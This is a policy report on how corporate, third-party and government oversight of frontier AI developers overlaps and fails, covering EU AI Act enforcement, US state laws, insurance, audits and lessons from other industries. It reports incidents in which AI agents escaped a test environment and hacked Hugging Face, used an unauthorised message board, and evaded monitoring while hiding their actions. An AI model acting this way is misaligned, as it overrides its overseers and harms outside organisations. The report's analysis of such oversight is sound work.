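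In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reports. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, but employees who are unsure which conversations with evaluators could get them fired will probably have fewer of them.

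Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox exposed the terms that May, and BTW Media later reported that OpenAI had dropped them.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has forbidden developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous channel for such reports. The act covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem, but not to METR or a newspaper. "Catastrophic" roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An OpenAI employee who was worried in May about agents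 using an unauthorised message board might have struggled to show that the act applied.

The European Union's whistleblower rules offer broader protection in one respect, because they can protect people who go public after official channels have failed. The rules were due to cover breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026.

Employees can also act openly and together. In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to act. Google employees had addressed their 2018 letter about military drones to their own management. Appealing to the government instead suggests that the 2026 signatories doubted their employers would do enough by themselves. They were deliberately trying to move work from one layer to another, but a letter cannot give a government the staff or legal powers to do it. Resigning can also have some effect. Amodei's essay promising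 embedded evaluators came after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken publicly about their fears.

### Investors without votes and insurers without cover

Investors can ask searching questions before they invest, but at AI companies they often get little control in return. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seat. After OpenAI's restructuring that October, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the new corporation, while the OpenAI Foundation appointed the directors. Large investors can still threaten to withhold the next payment. However, when OpenAI's investors put heavy pressure on the company in 2023, they were trying to get Altman reinstated rather than to make its models safer.

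Insurers have a more direct interest in safety because they pay for accidents. They can inspect a customer, charge more for careless work or refuse cover. Some would rather avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from policies, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These mostly affect businesses that use AI rather than the few companies that build the largest models.

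Developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, at least $1.7 billion would be uninsured. If a court held OpenAI liable, it would have to pay the rest from its own funds, and ultimately its investors'. Otherwise the victims would bear the loss, as they would if a smaller developer went bankrupt.

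When an insurer excludes a risk from a policy, the insured company may become more careful, since it must pay for its own accidents. But the insurer then has no reason to check that risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, instead tests customers' agents against its own safety standard. Nobody yet has enough claims data to know how well such insurers can judge the chance of a rare disaster.

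### What outsiders can find without permission

Journalists don't need a contract with a developer, and they check the evaluators' arrangements as well as the companies. In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because the companies feared exposing trade secrets. Within days, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The first article may have helped, but the negotiations were already under way.

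The press also has ties to the industry. Mother Jones disclosed below its criticism of OpenAI that its parent organisation is suing the company. Other publishers, including The Atlantic, have licensed their articles to OpenAI. Unlike evaluators, reporters cannot see a company's internal models, so they still depend on evaluators or leaks for the most important evidence.

Outsiders can collect some evidence themselves. *Signals in the Noise* identifies 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. Its priorities are conversations with AI systems that users publish, unexpected connections between servers, and cases in which a system gives a plausible account of its work while hiding what it is really doing. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has used published conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

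These methods can't detect a loss of control in real time or with much confidence, and many of the most useful records are in the private logs of developers and cloud providers. The study therefore treats public evidence as a guide to where to look, and argues that steady funding from outside the industry would help more than any other structural change. When it came out in June 2026, its researchers knew of no confirmed loss of control to test the methods on. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack would make a good first test because it left records on systems that OpenAI did not own.

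## When public oversight of AI is missing, late or divided

Evaluators and journalists can show that a developer has been careless, but only the state can force it to open its records or take a model off the market. As of December 2026, the European Union has these powers but has barely begun to use them. Neither the US federal government nor the United Kingdom has a law granting such powers over the most capable models. Some US states have passed laws for the largest developers, but these mostly let developers decide what counts as safe.

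### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties took effect in August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the European Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026, 20 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

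Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* how the office's powers build on one another. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can first demand documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Before giving an order, the office may negotiate with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises legally binding.

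The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for refusing to hand over information, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3 per cent for refusals too, which matches Article 101 of the Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, though Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests to model developers as legally binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information",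 which leaves some doubt about whether they are binding, because companies need not answer a "simple" request about other kinds of AI system.

OpenAI and Anthropic also received requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The AI Office therefore did not get the evidence it needed until it could compel the companies to provide it, and may not have got it even then.

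The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt the Act applies to the summer's incidents, but a Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the European market. If the experts are right, the EU can inspect a finished model in great detail but has little authority over the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

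By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breach or penalty. A fine could take some time, judging by the nearest precedent, the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission opened its first case under that law within months of gaining powers over the platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but for another year, anyone treated unfairly by a hiring system must rely on older laws and the employer's own checks.

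### Promises in Washington and no bill in London

The US federal government relies mostly on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". His appointment gives companies an official to answer to but does not legally require them to do so.

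An earlier episode shows how much the government relied on one company's judgment. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview widely, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It instead gave access to a group of infrastructure companies and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that no regulator could have required these steps or stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. The corporate layer handled the risk, probably well, but another company could have chosen differently.

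Congress is divided over what a law should contain. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden, or preempted, state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on these developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

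Trahan has since changed her position. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand and override only weaker ones. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The elections in November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They still lack the 60 votes most bills need to get past a Senate filibuster, and they are far from the two-thirds of both chambers needed to override a presidential veto. The new majority also disagrees about which committee should handle AI. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take some of their committees' jurisdiction.

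In September, a UK government update on AI listed no bill on the most advanced models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator.

### Forty people in the safety unit

The AI Office had more than 140 employees in mid-2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds.

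Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, described in the previous section, should take about 24 person-months and covers one kind of danger. Forty people have 480 person-months a year, enough for 20 assessments of that size if the whole unit did nothing else. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released at least four major models in September 2026 alone, a rate of at least 48 a year. The office would fall far behind if it tried to examine each release as closely as Apollo plans to examine OpenAI's models.

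A regulator with 40 people doesn't have to test every release. Many releases are small changes to models that somebody has already tested, and the regulator can read the developer's evidence and save its own tests for the worrying cases. That is a reasonable way to use its staff, but it makes the regulator dependent on the quality of that evidence.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes one source of help, a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the office has also been recruiting. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety unit is the right starting point, it would have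 to grow by roughly 41 per cent a year for four years to reach that number.

The AI Office's duties are growing at the same time. The law that postponed the high-risk rules also made the office the sole supervisor of AI systems that companies build on their own models. An EU ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The office shares enforcement of the ban with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It has also opened online channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should reveal problems that would otherwise stay hidden and add to its workload.

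Most of this load comes from legislation. The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest example of load that came from failures inside companies. The Commission has published no evidence that these inquiries delayed other cases.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute have a different weakness, because they test models by agreement with developers and cannot demand access. The British institute is much better funded, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, while Congress gave the American centre's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. By December 2025, the British institute had tested more than 30 models in about two years, or slightly more than one a month.

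Anthropic alone has promised at least $200 million a year for embedded evaluation, more than twice the British institute's budget. Public bodies could run more tests with that much money, but they would still need the developer's permission, and a British minister who disliked the results could not order the company to hold back the model.

### What the states have taken on

With no federal AI law, American states have started to write their own. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah and former Google employee, argues that states stepped in because Congress did not act (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By the industry's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. These cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to government purchases, and only a few deal with the conduct of the largest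 developers.

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028.

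The state laws are much narrower than the incidents of 2026 might suggest. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident when it causes death or bodily injury. It can also count when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a lawyer could argue that the best-known loss of control so far did not have to be reported.

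The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company in the top group and far less for OpenAI. The EU's limit of 3 per cent is 15 times as high even for that smallest company. But California's fines can add up over several violations, and its attorney general can also use other laws, as the lawsuit against OpenAI shows.

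State attorneys general may take on more AI oversight in 2027. Democrats won the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, according to Lau and colleagues. Iowa has led the states' joint demands on OpenAI, and its new attorney general will take over that effort in its early stages.

Private lawsuits have filled some gaps in public oversight. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The following week the company announced parental controls. The lawsuit may have led to a protection that no regulator had required, though it came too late for Adam, and OpenAI was already under pressure from the press.

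### Laws that send the work back to the company

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own framework and keep to it. The state does not decide how dangerous a model may be. The more a company promises, the more legal risk it takes on. It can also loosen its framework, provided it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change. From then on, only the looser promises bind it. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which shows how quickly such promises can change.

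The table compares the main measures in this respect.

| Measure | In force | Who decides how safe is safe enough | Can a public body stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Mostly the developer, under Commission review | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer | No |
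| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | The developer | No |

Even the EU leaves much of the decision to companies. Just Security notes that neither the Act nor its accompanying guidance specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. In the EU, though, the Commission can reject the developer's answer.

These laws do have some force. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its own framework without breaking any law written to prevent this. Now the attorney general can take the developer to court, and a journalist who finds that a company skipped a promised test may have found a violation. The law also gives the company's own staff more power, since a safety officer can tell a manager that skipping the test may be illegal.

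The state has delegated the hardest part of the work, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing, but it has far fewer technical staff than the FAA to check the results. Corporate oversight is both the first layer and the source of the standard that the third layer enforces. Because the state relies on that standard, its enforcement weakens when corporate oversight does, even if the attorney general's office has plenty of time and money.

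Audits could reduce that dependence if the auditors are good. In its early versions, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection could make developers less careful. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would require state employees to test the models.

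*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* calls voluntary commitments by AI companies the mechanism that actually governs the most capable systems. After the events of 2026, that is only partly true. Companies still write most of the content of these commitments, but some are now enforceable in California, and the Commission can compel answers.

### Is a patchwork too expensive?

Technology companies want Congress to replace the state laws with a single national standard. Differing state rules can conflict, as Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), points out. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. A large company can hire lawyers to work this out, but a small one may leave the state.

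CCIA's chief economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity, so it is weak evidence of how much those laws cost.

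The argument about small companies has little bearing on SB 53 and similar laws, which apply their heaviest duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. The states have also copied one another, and California's law, the failed Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act all use the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The argument about small companies is stronger against broad laws such as Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor signed in 2026 after CCIA asked him to veto it.

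A better objection to the patchwork is the burden it puts on overseers. If all 50 states required a report of the same incident, 50 offices would each need someone who could understand it, and few people in the United States have that expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* found a similar problem with the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Because each state decides for itself, one bad decision can't spoil the whole system, but nobody tracks errors across states or combines the data.

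Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, thinks Congress should make the strongest state protections national. A good federal law that did this could end much of the duplication. Trahan's version would remove weaker laws but leave stricter ones, so companies might still face several sets of rules. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as stricter, such as whether a 72-hour deadline with no audits is stricter than a 15-day deadline with an annual audit.

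### Could lawsuits and customers do the job?

Another view is that AI needs few special rules, because companies that hurt people already have to pay damages. A court acts after an injury, so it doesn't need to predict which dangers will matter. It hears both sides and sets the damages, which gives every developer a reason to avoid the same mistake in whatever way is cheapest. Customers add to the pressure by leaving companies they no longer trust.

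How well this works depends on whether the victims can win and the company can pay. Let Δ*p* be how much a precaution lowers the chance of an accident, *H* the harm the accident would do, *W* the most the company could pay, *s* the chance that the victims win, and *c* the cost of the precaution. Ignoring its reputation, a company that cares only about money takes the precaution if

*s* × Δ*p* × min(*H*, *W*) > *c*.

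Suppose a company can spend $50 million to lower the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and could pay the full $2 billion in damages. If the victims are sure to win, the precaution saves the company an expected $80 million, so it is worthwhile. If they win only half the time, it saves an expected $40 million, which is less than it costs, so the company skips it. Proving which model did what is hard when the company holds the logs, so victims of AI accidents quite likely have a low chance of winning.

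Now suppose the accident would do $20 billion of harm, the victims are sure to win, and the company can still pay only $2 billion. The precaution would prevent $800 million of expected harm, but the company would spend no more than $80 million on it. Lawsuits therefore work best for harms that are fairly common and easy to trace, and worst for the rare disasters that AI laws mostly target. They also do little about near misses. Control of the agent in the Australian Medicare portal did fail, but the agent seems to have harmed nobody, so there was little to sue over.

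Disclosure laws and lawsuits can help each other. If a developer must publish its framework and report incidents, victims have evidence to show a judge, which raises *s*. People who prefer courts to regulators therefore have a good reason to support laws like SB 53.

### Do early rules lock in mistakes?

Some good examples support the case against early regulation. Critics of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, said the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of danger. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, a law that applies only above a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations will not cover those models. The EU had to postpone its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026.

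Legislators can also correct early rules, as the EU did by moving its dates and Colorado did by rewriting its law. But corrections can weaken a law as well as improve it. EPIC said that Colorado's replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The state made the change while the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were suing over the original.

A ban on state laws would also be an early rule, and it would be harder to correct. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. During those years, states could not respond to a danger that nobody had foreseen when Congress voted. A legislature that puts off a law learns more about the technology only if somebody collects the information, and without reporting rules, much of it stays inside the companies.

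### Work that nobody was allowed to take up

States and courts have clearly taken on some of the work that the federal government left undone. States now require reports and published frameworks, attorneys general investigate, and courts hear cases. Federal inaction may not have caused all of this, since California often regulates technology early and some states might have passed similar laws even alongside a federal one. No one has shown that the new work has overloaded a state agency. New York's law is not yet in force, and California's is less than a year old.

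No one in the United States has taken on the power to stop a dangerous release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not grant it, and a state that sues must persuade a judge, which takes months. The EU can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but an American company could keep using it at home.

The federal government has also tried to keep states from regulating AI. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can override a law like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or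 Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that no federal statute barred state AI laws as of late November. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the agency can override those laws alone.

Federal pressure can work against a state bill without a statute. Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A House committee passed it without opposition. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

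In Utah, one part of the state declined to do the oversight work and then helped to stop another part from doing it. Power-grid models of cascading failure have no equivalent for this, because a failed line doesn't prevent other lines from carrying its current. No agency became overloaded in Utah, because the reports that HB 286 would have required never existed.

The bill did not stop Fiefia from beating a sitting state senator in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce it in 2027. If Congress adopts Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act, a stricter Utah law could survive a court challenge. But the bill would first have to pass the Utah Senate, and the White House could send another letter opposing it.

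## Ways to keep one failure from spreading

A developer's safety team, an evaluator or a legislature may stop doing its job, so the other overseers need some protection when that happens. Older industries have tried several kinds of protection, and which kind helps depends on how the failure spreads.

### Shared causes: does the layer count?

Chemical engineers apply a strict test for shared causes in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a method for deciding whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), companies developed LOPA in the 1990s as a quick method that uses cautious rules and rough estimates.

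The analyst picks one accident and the event that would start it. If that event happens *F* times a year, and the safeguards fail with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on when the plant needs them, the accident happens

*F* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × …

times a year. A safeguard may enter this multiplication only if it works independently of the starting event and of every other safeguard, in which case it is an independent protection layer. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's guide, explains that if two safeguards share a cause of failure, the analyst may count only one of them, and can choose the weaker to be cautious. If an operator's mistake starts the accident, an alarm that the same operator must answer doesn't count at all.

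Suppose a developer's own tests miss a new model's ability to break into other companies' computers, and its agents then try to do so. Two safeguards might prevent the break-in: a third-party audit that the developer pays for, and software that monitors the agents and stops them. Say the tests miss such an ability once every two years, the audit misses it one time in five, and the monitoring fails one time in ten. If we count both safeguards, we expect 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01 break-ins a year, or one a century. If we don't count the audit, we expect one every 20 years.

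To count, a safeguard must have seven attributes. A developer-paid audit could fall short on every one:

| Attribute | What it requires of the audit | How the audit could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | It can succeed when the developer's tests have failed | The auditor relies on those same tests |
| Functionality | It stops the danger in time | The auditor can only write a report |
| Integrity | It catches as many problems as the analyst assumed | Nobody has measured how many it catches |
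| Reliability | It keeps working for a stated period | The findings go out of date |
| Auditability | Somebody can check that it works | Nobody inspects the auditor |
| Access security | Nobody can weaken it without permission | The developer can narrow the auditor's access |
| Management of change | Somebody reviews changes before they happen | The developer alters the model without telling the auditor |

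The fee does not disqualify the audit by itself. It becomes a shared cause if a developer in a hurry both cuts its own tests and picks a lenient auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop for a favourable one. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay. (Several of them work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which know the problem well but might also gain from more demand for audits.)

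The auditor's reliance on the company for evidence is a bigger problem than the fee. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Under LOPA's rules, an audit that rests on the developer's test results earns no credit in this scenario, because the accident begins with those results being wrong. An auditor who tests the model separately might earn some, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a step in that direction by letting in embedded evaluators. The same audit could also earn credit against a different danger, such as an outsider stealing the model.

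An auditor's findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored what developers had written about their own safety rules. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, at 90 per cent each, scored above 25 per cent for having a board committee responsible for AI risk. Because the scores are based on documents, a company with a high score may still have a passive committee.

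Engineers who use LOPA professionally still count too many layers. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield, north of London, in 2005, operators of similar sites sent analyses to Britain's safety regulator. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of them. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller served more than one. One company treated a faulty gauge as the start of the accident and then counted that gauge's alarm as protection against it. Yet 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a new or better system for preventing overflows, so LOPA may have helped even when it was applied badly. The reviewers did not check whether anyone installed the systems.

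### Overload: reserves and slower releases

In the example with 100 problems, 19 escape when the developer finds only 60. If the second layer's capacity doubles from 20 to 40, eight problems reach the third layer and four escape.

Each extra place at the second layer prevents 0.8 escapes until that layer has 37.5 places, the point at which the third layer can keep up. From there to 40, each extra place prevents 0.4 escapes, and beyond 40 it prevents none. In a normal year, the developer finds 90 problems and only 10 reach the second layer, so 30 of the 40 places are empty, and a legislature looking for savings would probably notice them.

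Governments often build a reserve of staff only once a crisis has started. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, grew from about 4,500 employees in 2007 to about 8,000 by the end of 2010, largely by hiring temporary staff and bringing back retirees who had handled earlier bank failures. That worked because experienced people were available and the failures were spread over several years. The closest thing to such a reserve in AI is the European Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 experts. A larger reserve would have to draw on universities and the AI companies themselves, and its members would need security checks and some practice before an emergency.

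The other way to relieve a layer is to send it less work. In August 1981 most American air traffic controllers went on strike, and the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them. The FAA made airlines cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports so that the remaining controllers could handle the traffic. Later that year, the National Transportation Safety Board judged that the smaller system was operating safely, though it worried about the controllers' fatigue.

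An AI regulator could similarly make developers delay releases when reviewers fall behind. If the developer in the example spread its 100 problems over two years, 20 would reach the second layer each year. That layer would find 16, the third layer would find two of the remaining four, and two would escape. Four would escape over the two years, the same as with doubled capacity, but the regulator wouldn't have to hire anyone. The developer would bear the delay, so it would have a reason to catch more problems itself.

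A developer that has to wait for review before a release has a reason to press reviewers to hurry. Drug companies face a similar wait in the United States, where they cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Since 1992 they have paid fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. A rule that slows AI releases probably needs to let reviewers finish late.

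No government slows AI releases in this way. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that a developer can reduce the flow of new models, but OpenAI chose when to start and end them. A limit on public releases would also not have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Reliance: reports, surprise checks and peers

When layers of oversight rely on each other, the people running each layer need regular evidence of whether the others still work. Near misses can provide that evidence if someone reports them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and nearly hit the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

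In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for reporting mistakes, but airline staff were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If someone reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

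The system has received more than two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards, but people choose what to report, so the reports are a poor way to count them. Nobody can therefore say how many crashes the system has prevented. The IAEA's *Institutional Strength in Depth in the Nuclear Industry to Sustain Operational Excellence* (2023) lists the American aviation industry's collaboration on safety among its good practices for nuclear managers.

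Under California's SB 53, the state receives incident reports and can also fine the developer, so the arrangement resembles the FAA's first attempt at incident reporting more than NASA's system. A neutral body that offered some protection from fines might receive more reports of near misses. But removing names would do little to hide who filed a report, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Victims would also reasonably object if filing a report protected a company from paying for serious harm.

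Surprise checks work even when nobody wants to report their own failures. American workplace inspectors normally arrive without warning, and it is a crime to tip off an employer without permission. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection. Injuries fell 9.4 per cent more at these workplaces than at similar ones that the state had not picked, with no detectable loss of jobs. Random selection makes this better evidence than most research on inspections, because inspectors usually visit the worst employers most often.

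Inspectors can test the checkers too. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government testers got banned items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. An AI regulator could likewise hide known faults in the material it gives an evaluator. If the evaluator found 12 of 20, its estimated success rate would be 60 per cent, although with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. LOPA requires this kind of estimate, which AI audits lack. The METR researcher who played a misbehaving agent inside Anthropic did something similar, but with the company's agreement.

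The US nuclear industry chose to have its members inspect one another after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and give it a score. Other chief executives learn the score, but the public does not. A bad score can raise the plant's insurance premium.

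The average American plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and now has fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also became stricter after the accident, so their effects are hard to separate. INPO also needed the regulator's help. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's chairman and president both left the following year.

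Anthropic and OpenAI came closest to this in 2025, when each tested some of the other's released models but did not inspect its safety teams. Most American power companies in 1979 had local monopolies and little to lose by letting a neighbouring company inspect them. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, so they would probably need a neutral body to hire the inspectors. Like the power companies, though, they have a reason to accept inspection, since a disaster at one developer could bring strict new rules for all.

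### Delay: powers that start at a trigger

The regulators supervising Silicon Valley Bank knew about serious problems and spent months deciding what to do. A trigger set in advance removes some of that discretion. A 1991 law requires American regulators to restrict a bank as its capital falls past fixed thresholds. Once its tangible equity drops to 2 per cent of its assets, they normally have 90 days to close it.

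Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest banks have had to explain in resolution plans, or "living wills", how they could go bankrupt without wrecking the financial system. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest American banks. They also rejected Wells Fargo's second attempt and stopped the bank from expanding in certain ways until it produced a better plan.

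Both tools have a mixed record. The capital thresholds never took effect at Silicon Valley Bank because its official capital ratios left out most of the losses on its securities. Switzerland had a plan for winding up Credit Suisse, but when the bank got into trouble in 2023, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it instead. These tools work only if the trigger measures the right thing and someone is willing to use the plan.

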